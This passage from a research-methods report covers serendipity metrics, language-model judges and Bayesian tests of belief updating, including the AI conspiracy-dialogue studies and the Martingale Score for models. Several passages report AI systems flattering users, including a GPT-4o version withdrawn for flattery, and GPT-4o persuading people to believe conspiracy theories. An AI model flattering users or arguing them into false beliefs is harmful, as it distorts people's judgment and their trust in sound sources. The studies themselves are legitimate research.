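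The comparison between recommenders is stronger evidence because the researchers randomly assigned people to them. One of the four recommenders showed everyone assigned to it the product with the most clicks. People rated this product the most unexpected and were least satisfied with it. A standard calculation of unexpectedness that used popular products as its baseline would have counted it as expected.

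The same team kept the survey open until March 2018 and used the larger sample to test the formulas. In *User Validation of Recommendation Serendipity Metrics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019), they calculated 22 measures of surprise for 11,429 users and compared them with the users' own ratings. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

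| Measure of surprise | Correlation with felt unexpectedness | Correlation with felt serendipity |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recommender (three versions) | 0.09 to 0.12 | −0.07 to 0.00 |
| Unpopularity (six versions) | 0.01 to 0.05 | −0.05 to −0.01 |
| Average distance from past clicks in the product category tree | 0.13 | 0.04 |

These correlations are very low. When the researchers multiplied each measure by relevance, the five best combinations had correlations with serendipity of 0.50 to 0.62. But the relevance score was the person's answer to another question in the same survey, so a platform that has only click records can't use it. Even when multiplied by relevance, the two versions of the simple recommender for which they reported results reached only 0.02 and 0.12. One probable reason is that these versions give a product a score of zero if it belongs to a category the person already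 clicks on, and the average person had clicked on about 1,500 products in three months.

Serendipity may not always make people more satisfied. In the Taobao survey, it was one of the best predictors of satisfaction. But Chen and colleagues also describe a 2018 survey by Kotkov and colleagues, who tested eight definitions of serendipity with 475 MovieLens users. Most kinds of serendipity broadened people's preferences, and none affected their satisfaction. The results may differ because serendipity affects people differently when they choose films than when they shop, or because the surveys asked different questions.

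Binst and Smets blame part of the confusion on questionnaires. Many studies use a standard questionnaire called ResQue, which doesn't ask about serendipity, so researchers use its novelty questions instead. These can't distinguish a welcome discovery from something merely unfamiliar. To write better questions, Binst and Smets watched 27 people use apps such as Instagram, YouTube and Spotify, then asked them to explain how they understood each question. The resulting questionnaire covers whether the user came across the item by luck, whether it was refreshing and whether it enriched them. Interviews like these can show whether people understand the questions, but a larger study is needed to show whether the scores are stable or predict what people do later.

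### Using language models as judges

Surveys are slow and expensive, so several teams have used language models to predict how serendipitous a person would find an item. Kang, Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of LLMs for Serendipity Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, tested this on the Taobao survey and the MovieLens data. They gave each model the last ten items in a person's history and prompted it to rate the serendipity of the next one from 1 to 5.

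| Method | Correlation with Taobao ratings | Correlation with MovieLens ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing formula | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4 without examples | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4 with five examples | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Best combination of three models and extra data | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Language models did better than the formulas, but their best correlation with people's ratings was 0.22, which accounts for less than 5% of the variation. Even that figure may be too high, because Kang and colleagues tried every combination of models and extra data and reported the best result. The MovieLens ratings are also an imperfect measure of serendipity, because the survey didn't ask about it directly and the researchers instead averaged three answers related to unexpectedness. For Taobao, the most helpful extra information about users was their score on a curiosity quiz, which most platforms don't have.

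Tokutake and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini and a version of Llama to classify 2,150 MovieLens items as serendipitous, neutral or not serendipitous. The best accuracy was 47%. By their count, 1,343 of the items were not serendipitous, so a program that always gave that answer would have been right 62% of the time.

They then used the GPT-4o-mini judge to compare six recommenders. On Goodreads book ratings, the highest average score went to a recommender that suggests items disliked by people with opposite tastes. Users went on to rate only 0.04% of its suggestions highly, compared with 1.26% for the most accurate recommender. These figures understate accuracy because people can't rate books they never come across, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the judge gave books higher scores for being strange. When the researchers counted only the books that the judge rated 4 or 5, other recommenders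 did better.

Newer models may do better, since both teams tested models that are now well behind the best available. But a model given only ten past items can't detect that someone already owns a camera or heard about a book from a friend. Before using a language model as a judge, an analyst should check its ratings against a few hundred from the platform's own users and compare it with a program that always gives the most common answer.

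### Random items and clicks

Recommending items at random is the easiest way to raise unexpectedness. A random list shares almost nothing with what any sensible simple recommender would suggest, so nearly all of it counts as unexpected. Serendipity is harder to raise this way because the user also has to value the items, but how much this protects the measure depends on how accurately value is measured.

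Most platforms use clicks to judge whether people value an item. A click shows that a headline or picture caught someone's attention before they saw the story itself. People click on things they turn out to dislike, so a random story could count as serendipitous just because its headline is shocking. People can also learn something useful from a headline without clicking.

Clicks can be a misleading measure even when people like what they find. In the Taobao survey, over 17% of the people who saw a product from the serendipity-oriented recommender clicked on it again later that day, compared with 6% or fewer for the other three recommenders. But the serendipity-oriented recommender learned from the order in which people click on products, so it may have picked products they were about to look for anyway. Chen and colleagues say they can't claim the recommendation caused the clicks.

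It is better to ask a small random sample of users, some time after they read or watched the item, whether they were glad to have seen it. If that isn't possible, finishing, saving or returning to an item is probably better evidence than a click, though it still misses value that people don't act on.

### Live experiments

Platforms have also tried showing people more unfamiliar items, which engineers call exploration. *An Industrial Framework for Personalized Serendipitous Recommendation in E-commerce* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2023) describes a test on the Chinese shopping site JD.com in which the number of novel items shown rose by 3.23% and the number clicked rose by 1.38%. Clicks per novel item shown therefore fell by nearly 2%. Reporting only the increase in novel items shown would have overstated the increase in clicks on them.

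Several larger experiments have used language models to suggest new interests on video platforms with billions of users. *Serendipitous Recommendation with Multimodal LLM* (2025) gave such a system and the existing one equal shares of traffic for over 30 days and found that the new system's recommendations were more novel and of better quality. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) added two generated interests to each request, one summarizing what the user already liked and one suggesting something new. Users explored more topics outside their usual ones, mainly because of the interest that suggested something new.

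Language models may help here because ordinary exploration models learn from past jumps between interests. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) points out that those models are still subject to the feedback loop. If the platform has never shown gardening videos to football fans, its logs contain no evidence that football fans might like them.

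These experiments compare one recommender with another, so they can't show whether feeds are still narrowing overall. A new system could score better than the old one just by narrowing people's feeds more slowly.

Short experiments can also make exploration look worse than it is. Xu, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Values of Exploration in Recommender Systems*, describe the common belief that exploration worsens users' experience at first and helps only later, once the system has learned from it. Bi, Chi and colleagues (2023) note that ordinary tests often find no effect on engagement, or a negative one. This is partly because the system can also recommend good videos found through exploration to the comparison group. Bi and colleagues therefore split the catalog along with the users, so that each group benefits only from its own discoveries. Their work is mostly about helping new videos reach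 an audience, which is different from helping users find new topics.

### Using serendipity in a test for narrowing

Serendipity is useful in a test for narrowing because it can help separate what the system offers from what the user wants. The score is the product of two shares:

serendipity = (share of the list that is unexpected) × (share of the unexpected items that are useful)

Suppose a reader's score falls from 0.3 in January, when three of six unexpected stories were useful, to 0.1 in June. If the app showed two unexpected stories in June and one was useful, it is offering fewer unexpected stories, but the reader still finds half of them useful. If it showed six and one was useful, it is offering as many unexpected stories as before. The reader's interests may have settled, or the app may be choosing badly. Studies should report both the share of stories that are unexpected and the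 share of those that are useful, using lists of the same length and the same simple recommender throughout.

A high serendipity score doesn't rule out narrowing. Binst and Smets include a kind of serendipity they call taste-deepening, in which content typical for the user reveals something they hadn't noticed. Someone whose feed has shrunk to cello videos could truthfully report many such moments in a questionnaire.

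A low score can also be misleading, because people don't always value what they need to know. Solid evidence that the rail line will make money would be unexpected for the rail sceptic, who might find it irritating and rate it useless. It would then add nothing to the serendipity score, while the restored tide mill would add a full point.

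## Testing whether people respond to evidence

To find out whether people would change their minds if given a good reason to, a researcher has to give them evidence and measure how far their beliefs move, because measures of diversity and serendipity can't show this.

In the basic test, a researcher asks someone how likely a claim is, shows them evidence of known strength and asks again. The researcher then compares the change in the person's answer with the change required by Bayes' rule, the probability formula for combining a starting belief with new evidence.

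### Scoring one person's answers

Many experiments use colored balls because the experimenter then knows exactly how strong the evidence is. *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (2024) describes the standard version. Two boxes each hold 100 red and blue balls. The experimenter picks a box at random, with probabilities the participant knows, then draws a ball from it and reveals the color. The participant estimates the probability that the ball came from the left box.

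Suppose the left box has a 0.70 chance of being picked and holds 20 blue balls, while the right box holds 80. A draw from the right box is four times as likely to be blue. The odds in favor of the left box start at 0.70 to 0.30, or 2.33 to 1. If a blue ball is drawn, dividing those odds by four gives 0.58 to 1, which is a 0.37 probability that the left box was picked.

The same calculation works for a real claim if the evidence comes from a source with a known record. Suppose a user thinks there is a 0.70 chance that a planned rail line will lose money. An auditor then predicts that it will make money. For similar lines, the auditor correctly predicted 80% of the profits and 80% of the losses, so this prediction is four times as likely if the line will make money as if it will lose money (0.8 compared with 0.2). The user should therefore lower their estimate to 0.37, but they lower it only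 to 0.60.

Researchers usually score the answer in log-odds, which are ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p:

| | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| After the evidence, by Bayes' rule | 0.37 | −0.54 |
| After the evidence, as reported | 0.60 | 0.41 |

The required move is ln 4, or 1.39. The user moved 0.44, which is about 32% of that.

Log-odds are useful because a given piece of evidence should shift them by the same amount for everyone, whatever they believed before. But the change in probability depends on the starting point. The auditor's prediction should lower a confidence of 0.70 by 0.33, but a confidence of 0.95 by only 0.12. A researcher who compared these drops directly could wrongly conclude that the more confident person was more stubborn.

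The drawback is that answers of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, and people give them often. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) covers visitors to the website of DebunkBot, a chatbot that argues against conspiracy theories. The most common pair of answers, given by 9% of visitors, was 100% both before and after the conversation. A researcher can replace 100% with 99% or 99.9%, but these have log-odds of 4.6 and 6.9, so it's important to check whether the results depend on the choice. Another 3% of visitors answered 50% both times. The slider started at 50%, so some of them may have continued without moving it.

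### Estimating the response across many answers

To combine many answers, researchers often use a model that the economist David Grether published in 1980. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) gives it in a form that an ordinary linear regression can estimate:

log-odds after = a × ln(L) + b × log-odds before

Here L is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false, so log L is negative for evidence against the claim. Someone who follows Bayes' rule has a = 1 and b = 1. If a is below 1, the person under-reacts to evidence. If b is below 1, they give too little weight to what they believed before. This is called base-rate neglect, and it pulls their answers toward 0.5.

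The researcher can't separate the two errors using one answer. The user who reported 0.60 might have a = 0.32 and b = 1, or a = 0.20 and b = 0.8. The researcher therefore needs answers that cover a range of starting beliefs and strengths of evidence. Careless answers tend to push the estimate of b toward zero, because they add random errors to the reported starting belief. In experiments with boxes, the researcher can reduce this problem by using the true starting probability as an instrument, a variable that predicts the reported belief but doesn't share its errors. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* does this.

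A person can also respond well to welcome evidence and badly to unwelcome evidence. To detect this, the researcher splits the evidence term in two:

log-odds after = b × log-odds before + c₁ × E₁ + c₂ × E₂

E₁ is ln(L) when the evidence supports the side the person already leaned toward, and zero otherwise. E₂ is ln(L) when the evidence goes against that side, and zero otherwise. Their coefficients, c₁ and c₂, should both be 1. If c₂ is lower than c₁, the person updates less on evidence against their side than on evidence for it.

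Suppose the auditor had predicted a loss instead. The user should have gone from 0.70 to 0.90 but went to 0.85, which is 64% of the required move. If b is 1, then c₁ is 0.64 and c₂ is 0.32. Two equally reliable, independent auditors who disagreed would leave a Bayesian at 0.70, but this user would end up at about 0.78. Someone with the same habits who started at 0.30 would end up at about 0.22, so the two would be further apart after seeing the same evidence.

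### Getting honest answers and ruling out other causes

People may not report what they believe, especially about politics. *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* uses a payment rule called the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method to make honesty the best strategy. In a typical version, the participant reports how likely a claim is to be true, as a probability, and the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is higher than the report, the participant wins a prize with a probability equal to that number. Otherwise, they win the prize if the claim is true.

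Suppose someone believes the chance is 0.70. If they report 0.50 and the computer draws 0.60, they get a 60% chance of winning instead of what they consider a 70% chance. If they report 0.90 and the computer draws 0.80, they get what they consider a 70% chance instead of an 80% chance. Reporting 0.70 avoids both losses. The rule works only if someone can find out whether the claim is true, so for the rail line a researcher might ask about next year's construction costs rather than profits over 30 years.

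Beliefs can also move for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Many studies accept only people who rate a claim above 50%. Some will have rated it higher than they normally would, so their second ratings will tend to be lower whatever happens in between. To measure this drift, the researcher gives a randomly chosen group placebo evidence, which has the same length and format as the real evidence but no bearing on the claim. If the placebo moves people like the rail-line user from 0.70 to 0.66, drift accounts for 0.18 of the user's 0.44 move in log-odds. The auditor's prediction then produced about 19% of the required move, rather than 32%.

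A useful extra check is to show everyone one item for the claim and one item of equal strength against it, in random order. If people on both sides become more confident, they are probably updating more on the item that supports their own view.

The researcher should also ask participants about their beliefs again days or weeks later, because people sometimes agree with an argument while it is in front of them and then return to their earlier view. Those who don't answer the follow-up may differ from those who do, so it's worth checking how the result would change if everyone who didn't answer had returned to their original beliefs.

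### Testing whether an AI system lowers responsiveness

To test an AI system, researchers randomly assign people to use it or not, then measure how they respond to evidence. For example, half the participants might use an assistant for news and politics for a month while the other half do not. Everyone then gets the same evidence about the same claims from a source other than the assistant. If c₂ is 0.30 among the people who used the assistant and 0.50 among the others, the assistant reduced users' response to unwelcome evidence by 40%. Flattering assistants are an obvious candidate for this test.

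Comparing people who already use the assistant with people who don't would be much weaker than assigning people at random, because stubborn people might be more likely to choose an assistant that agrees with them. Comparing only how far beliefs fell would also be a mistake. If a month with the assistant had made people more confident, they should move fewer percentage points even if they respond to evidence perfectly.

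A few details can still spoil the comparison:

- The evidence has to be new to both groups. If the assistant has already told its users about the auditor's prediction, they have no reason to move when they hear it again.
- The researcher should decide at random whether each person gets evidence for or against a claim. What counts as unwelcome should depend on which side the person leaned toward before the month began, since the assistant may have changed that.
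- Some of the claims should be on subjects that people didn't discuss with the assistant. A lower response on those too would suggest a general change in how people treat evidence.

The test is expensive, partly because detecting a difference between two coefficients takes many more people than showing that evidence moves beliefs at all.

### How people respond without an AI system

In experiments with boxes and balls, people usually change their beliefs too little in response to evidence. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) treats this under-reaction as the standard result, citing a review by Daniel Benjamin first released as *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (2018). But it also cites newer experiments in which people gave new evidence too much weight, and over-reaction was the most common pattern in its own estimates for individuals, followed by base-rate neglect.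 A few people changed their beliefs in the wrong direction. An untreated group therefore won't necessarily have a coefficient of 1, so a coefficient below 1 doesn't show that an AI system had an effect. The coefficient has to be compared with that of similar untreated people who took the same test.

The political scientist Alexander Coppock argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) that political evidence mostly doesn't produce worse results than other evidence, even though people often care which side is right. In the randomized experiments he draws on, some people saw political information and others didn't. Groups that disagreed at the start moved toward the position the information supported, by roughly similar amounts. In an earlier article, *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock report three survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and capital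 punishment. They found no evidence that unwelcome information made people hold their original views more strongly.

These experiments are good evidence that people don't generally become more stubborn when someone contradicts them. They are less informative about how far people should have changed their beliefs, because nobody knew how strong the information was. Both sides could have shifted in the same direction by similar amounts and still have shifted too little.

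### AI dialogues about conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a harder case, since psychologists have often thought that believers resist counter-evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested this with 2,190 Americans. Each described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo condensed the theory into one statement, and the participant rated from 0 to 100 how likely the statement was to be true. The researchers then randomly assigned people either to three rounds of conversation in which the model argued against the theory or to a conversation about an unrelated topic.

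In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group. In the second, it fell 12.3 points more. After the conversations in the first experiment, belief had fallen below the midpoint of the scale for 27.4% of those who discussed their theory, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The researchers asked again after 10 days and two months and found no significant return toward the original beliefs. Even if the 14% who missed the follow-up had fully returned to their original beliefs, the effect would have been 12.7 points. The effect was smaller, at 5.8 points, among people who considered the theory extremely important to their worldview.

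Those are the figures as first published. *Science*, which published the study, later issued an expression of concern. According to Phelan's summary, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. The researchers reported that the corrected analysis gave results of similar size. In the September 2026 version of their data archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, the first experiment has 748 people and the second has 1,346, and the reduction is still about 20%.

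Other experiments make it unlikely that the effect came from those errors. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The original researchers and their collaborators have also found the effect in new samples. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two more experiments, with 2,193 people, that removed possible causes one at a time. The effect persisted when the researchers told people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, or replaced it with a single tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade people without facts or arguments.

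*Just the Facts* also tested whether its method of measuring belief had produced the result. In the original procedure, people explained their evidence before first rating their belief, which might have affected that rating. The statement they rated also often included their evidence, so a lower rating could have meant only that they now thought one of their reasons was wrong. The researchers changed each of these features in turn, and the effect remained.

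The effect doesn't seem to depend on knowing that the source is an AI either. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment with 955 people in which the conversations still reduced conspiracy beliefs when participants thought they were talking to a human.

People may need evidence that addresses their own reasons for a belief. The New Atlas article *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes experiments with 1,514 Americans who held conspiracy beliefs about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. A chatbot lowered belief by about seven points compared with an unrelated conversation, and was roughly five to seven times as effective as a fact sheet with 15 cited pieces of information. A researcher who had used only the fact sheet might have concluded that these people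 hardly respond to evidence. Comparing groups requires giving everyone the same evidence, but generic evidence may miss the reasons that matter to them. Researchers could compromise by preparing several items for each claim, asking people for their reasons in advance, and using the same rule in both groups to choose which item each person gets.

*A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) criticizes the field's reliance on ratings taken shortly before and after a conversation. The two-month follow-up partly answers this criticism. The paper also objects that ratings don't show whether someone weighed the arguments or just deferred to a machine that seemed authoritative, and this objection is harder to answer. In *Just the Facts*, removing the arguments weakened the effect, which suggests that they matter, but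 people can also defer to a source because it gives a lot of facts.

None of these experiments shows whether using AI makes people less responsive to evidence later. The AI supplied the evidence, so the experiments measure how people respond to the AI as a source. They also can't show whether 17 points was too much or too little, because nobody measured how strong the AI's arguments were.

### When the strength of the evidence is in dispute

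Most real evidence doesn't come with a likelihood ratio. Experts might disagree about whether a new cost estimate is twice or ten times as likely if the rail line will lose money than if it won't. Such disagreement makes it hard to defend any claim that a person's belief moved 32% as far as it should have. A researcher can ask several experts to estimate the strength of the evidence independently and report the result for the whole range of their estimates, but that range may be too wide to be useful.

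The comparison between randomized groups is much less sensitive to errors in the estimated strength of the evidence. Suppose the same evidence moves people by 0.44 in log-odds after a month with the assistant and by 0.66 without it. If the evidence has a strength of 4, the coefficients are 0.32 and 0.48. If it has a strength of 10, they are 0.19 and 0.29. Either way, the assistant's users moved two-thirds as far. The experiment can therefore show that the assistant changed people's response, though not which group was closer to the correct one. When nobody can estimate the strength at all, the Martingale Score can be used instead. It tests whether people's prior beliefs predict how those beliefs will change.

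A small change in belief may also reflect distrust of the source. The user who moved only to 0.60 may have thought there was an even chance that the rail company had paid the auditor to predict a profit whatever the truth. The auditor would then predict a profit with probability 0.9 if the line will make money and 0.6 if it will lose money, so the prediction would be only 1.5 times as likely if the user is wrong as if the user is right. Bayes' rule would require a move from 0.70 to 0.61, so the user's answer would be almost exactly right.

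Some participants in the 2024 conspiracy experiments gave reasons of this kind. Wardle and colleagues quote one who told the chatbot that it "takes anything that is written out or told to you as the truth". If accurate, that is a sensible reason to discount a source. Costello and colleagues also found that the conversations had a larger effect on people who already had more trust in generative AI and institutions.

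The researcher can handle this by asking the user about the source before revealing its conclusion. The user estimates how likely this auditor would be to predict a profit if the line were going to make money, and how likely if it were going to lose money. The ratio of the two answers measures how strong the user thinks the evidence is. Comparing that ratio with how far the user's belief moves tests whether they follow their own view of the source. Comparing it with the auditor's record tests whether that view is reasonable. Someone in what Nguyen calls an echo chamber could pass the first test and fail the second, because they have learned to distrust reliable outsiders. Both results belong in the report of an experiment, since an assistant could do harm by teaching people to distrust good sources even if their reasoning stayed the same.

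An increase in responsiveness is also not always an improvement. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 2,724 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned GPT-4o to argue for or against it. In the first of three experiments, which used a version without safeguards, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points and arguing for it raised belief by 13.7. The standard version produced similar changes in both directions. People also rated the AI's arguments as stronger, and said they had learned more, when it argued for the conspiracy theory.

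Telling the AI to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories, and a corrective conversation reversed the beliefs it had created. But a test that rewarded any large change of mind would have given the misleading conversations a high score. The coefficients should be close to 1, and checking this requires both weak and strong evidence. Someone who drops from 0.70 to 0.37 because of evidence with a strength of 1.5 has moved more than three times as far as they should.

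## Testing belief records when the evidence is unknown

An analyst often has a record of what people believed but not of the evidence they saw. Suppose the news app asks its readers each month how likely various claims are. The readers also watch television and talk to friends, so nobody knows what evidence reached them or how strong it was. The analyst can't work out how far each belief should have moved, but can still check whether the beliefs changed in a pattern that wouldn't be expected from a Bayesian.

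### Why nobody can predict a Bayesian's next change

If someone expects to be more confident next month, they already have a reason to be more confident now. For a Bayesian, the average of the beliefs they might hold after seeing new evidence therefore equals the belief they hold today. Statisticians call this the martingale property:

E[b_after | b_before] = b_before

In this example, the auditor correctly predicts 80% of profits and 80% of losses, and a user thinks there is a 0.70 chance that the rail line will lose money. If that starting belief is right, the chance that the auditor predicts a loss is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.62. The last column shows the user from earlier who changes their belief too little, especially when the evidence is unwelcome.

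| Auditor's prediction | Chance | Bayesian's new belief | Under-reacting user's new belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Profit | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Average | | 0.70 | 0.755 |

The Bayesian's belief is more likely to rise than to fall, but the possible fall is larger, so the average change is zero. An analyst who only counted how often beliefs rose would wrongly conclude that the Bayesian was biased. The under-reacting user's belief rises by 0.055 on average, toward what the user already thought. With enough records, an analyst could detect this drift without knowing anything about the auditor.

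### The Martingale Score

To measure this drift, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, regress the change in belief, Δb, on the belief before the change:

Δb = β₀ + β₁ × b_before + error

The Martingale Score, M, is the estimated slope:

M = Cov(Δb, b_before) / Var(b_before)

For a Bayesian, the expected slope is zero because the covariance between the change in belief and the starting belief, E[Δb × b_before] − E[Δb] × E[b_before], is zero. The average change is zero at every starting belief, so the average of the change times the starting belief is zero, and that is the first term. The average change is therefore also zero overall, which makes the second term zero.

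A positive slope means high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones. Suppose half of the users start at 0.70 and half at 0.30, and all of them under-react like the user in the table. On average, those who start at 0.70 move up by 0.055 and those who start at 0.30 move down by 0.055. The slope is 0.11/0.40, or about 0.28.

The records need to cover many unrelated claims. If everyone is rating the same rail line and the auditor predicts a profit, a Bayesian who starts at 0.50 should fall by 0.30, while one who starts at 0.90 should fall by only 0.21. The slope of belief change against starting belief is then 0.23, so two people who updated perfectly would appear entrenched. Across many claims with separate evidence, these chance effects average out.

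The slope can also miss a drift that affects everyone equally. If readers hold beliefs between 0.7 and 0.8 and all become 0.1 more confident, the slope is zero and the whole change appears in β₀. Analysts should report β₀ too and include claims that people doubt as well as claims they believe.

### Results for language models

He and colleagues calculated the score for language models, not for human users. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4 on three kinds of question:

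- *Forecasting*: whether events listed on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket would happen.
- *Value-laden questions*: claims from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite counterarguments.
- *Paper review*: whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given information such as its abstract and reviews.

The models either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated a copy of themselves. They were given no special instructions, a prompt to question their own opinion, or a prompt to argue only for it. This gave 108 setups, 54 of which used chain of thought. To measure beliefs, the researchers had GPT-4o read the reasoning and give a probability after each step.

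| Domain | Positive slopes, chain of thought | Mean slope, chain of thought | Positive slopes, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 18 of 18 | 0.037 | 6 of 18 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 18 of 18 | 0.103 | 17 of 18 |
| Paper review | 15 of 18 | 0.057 | 18 of 18 |

The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 chain-of-thought setups, and 48 of those slopes were statistically significant. A slope of 0.103 means that a belief of 0.8 gains about 0.06 on a belief of 0.2 with each step of reasoning, so the effect could become large over a long answer. (The paper gives a mean of 0.086 for paper review, but this matches its individual results only if the minus signs are ignored.)

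All three negative slopes came from paper review when models were prompted to argue only for the existing opinion. This casts some doubt on the score, because that prompt should have produced the most entrenchment. He et al. conclude that debate reduces entrenchment, but the evidence is mixed. None of the forecasting debates had a significant slope, while in paper review, debate had a higher slope than chain of thought in 13 of 18 comparisons.

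To check whether the Martingale Score measures something that matters, the researchers compared it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). Lower Brier scores are better, and always answering 0.5 gives 0.25. In forecasting with chain of thought, setups with a Martingale Score near zero did slightly better than 0.25, while those around 0.04 did worse. He and colleagues say this demonstrates that entrenchment causes errors, but a correlation between setups can't establish that, even with controls for the model and prompt. They also used the absolute value of the Martingale Score, which doesn't distinguish entrenchment from its opposite. They found no clear link in paper review, and suggest that acceptance decisions may be too noisy to serve as correct answers.

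The choice of judge made only a moderate difference. Ratings from three other language models correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.75 to 0.78, and those from two human judges, who rated 20 and 18 problems, correlated at 0.88 and 0.72. He and colleagues conclude that bias in the judge is very unlikely to explain their results. This seems too strong, because judges can agree and still share a bias. The researchers also prompted the judge to give its own probability as an outside observer. If a model had settled on an answer from the start but explained it gradually, a cautious judge might have become more confident with each step. This would produce a positive slope from the judge's updating rather than the model's.

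This is a problem with the measurement, and doesn't make it pointless to talk about a model's beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, find that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs, in the sense that a degree of belief inferred from their outputs helps predict how they respond to new prompts.

He and colleagues also tested the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 because it flattered users. Its chain-of-thought slope on r/ChangeMyView was 0.070, compared with 0.067 for a later version, although the prompts were different. No users took part, so the test doesn't show whether the flattery entrenched anyone's beliefs. The researchers did not apply the score to people who use recommenders or train models on it, and they leave both for future work.

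### Comparing movement with uncertainty

The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use the martingale property in a different test. They start from the idea that people who keep changing their minds should, on average, be learning something. For a belief b that changes over several periods, they define:

movement = Σ (b_next − b)²

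uncertainty = b × (1 − b)

Uncertainty is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever the evidence. To see why, subtract the fall in uncertainty from the movement for a single change. The squared terms in b_next cancel, leaving:

movement − fall in uncertainty = (2b − 1) × (b − b_next)

The first factor is known before the change, and the second is zero on average for a Bayesian, so a Bayesian's expected difference is zero. The difference is negative when beliefs drift away from 0.5 and positive when they drift back toward it.

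For the Bayesian who hears the auditor, expected movement and the expected fall in uncertainty are both 0.067. For the under-reacting user, expected movement is 0.018 and the expected fall in uncertainty is 0.040. On average, this user's beliefs move less than half as much as a Bayesian's would for the same fall in uncertainty.

The test is closely related to the Martingale Score, M. For single changes, if the average starting belief is 0.5, the average difference between movement and the fall in uncertainty equals −2 × M × Var(b_before). The test also detects some drifts that the score misses. For example, if everyone goes from 0.8 to 0.9, movement is 0.01 and uncertainty falls by 0.07. The test can't detect any error in a change that starts at 0.5, because 2b − 1 is zero there.

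Too much movement is easier to establish than too little. If a Bayesian starts at 0.5 and eventually learns the truth, the chance that total movement exceeds 2.69 is at most 5%, so one very erratic record can be enough to reject Bayesian updating. One very steady record isn't enough, because a Bayesian can also produce one. Suppose a politician has an even chance of reaching election day without a gaffe that would lose them the election. Each day without a gaffe makes a Bayesian observer slightly more confident of a win. If the gaffe never comes, the observer goes from 0.5 to 1 in tiny steps, with almost no total movement.

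Detecting entrenchment takes many records. Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who gave each new piece of evidence only 85% of its proper weight. Their test detected the error 13% of the time with 10 records and 63% of the time with 100. Each simulated record contained a long series of signals, so an app that surveys each user monthly for only a few months would probably need far more people.

Augenblick and Rabin also applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified, which is the opposite of entrenchment. Volunteers whose beliefs moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second half. The organizers had encouraged volunteers to update their forecasts, so ordinary news readers may behave differently.

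*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied both tests to AI systems that planned experiments. Five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose batches of experiments over ten rounds, seeing the results of each batch before choosing the next. One task was to find the best combination of ingredients for a chemical reaction. A judge, GPT-5-mini, read the reasoning and estimated how likely the model thought each ingredient was to be in the best combination.

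Both tests indicated over-reaction. Beliefs moved more than the fall in uncertainty justified, and the slopes were negative. Beliefs moved most after the first results, about three times as much as in later rounds. Akke and colleagues got the same result when they inferred beliefs from the experiments the models chose.

This doesn't necessarily contradict He and colleagues, because their chain-of-thought models received no new evidence while reasoning, whereas the models in the newer study received results after every round. A model might stick more closely to its first opinion when it reasons without new evidence and still over-react to new data. An analyst should therefore test an assistant in the setting where people use it.

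### People who never update

Someone whose beliefs never change passes both tests, because the slope, the movement and the fall in uncertainty are all zero. A Bayesian who had received no information would have the same record, so the tests can't distinguish the two.

People who almost never update also come close to passing. The table shows the average belief of a user who starts at 0.70, hears the auditor's prediction and, whichever way it goes, moves only part of the required distance in log-odds.

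| Share of the required move | Average belief afterward | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.700 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.715 | +0.015 |
| 10% | 0.706 | +0.006 |
| 0% | 0.700 | 0 |

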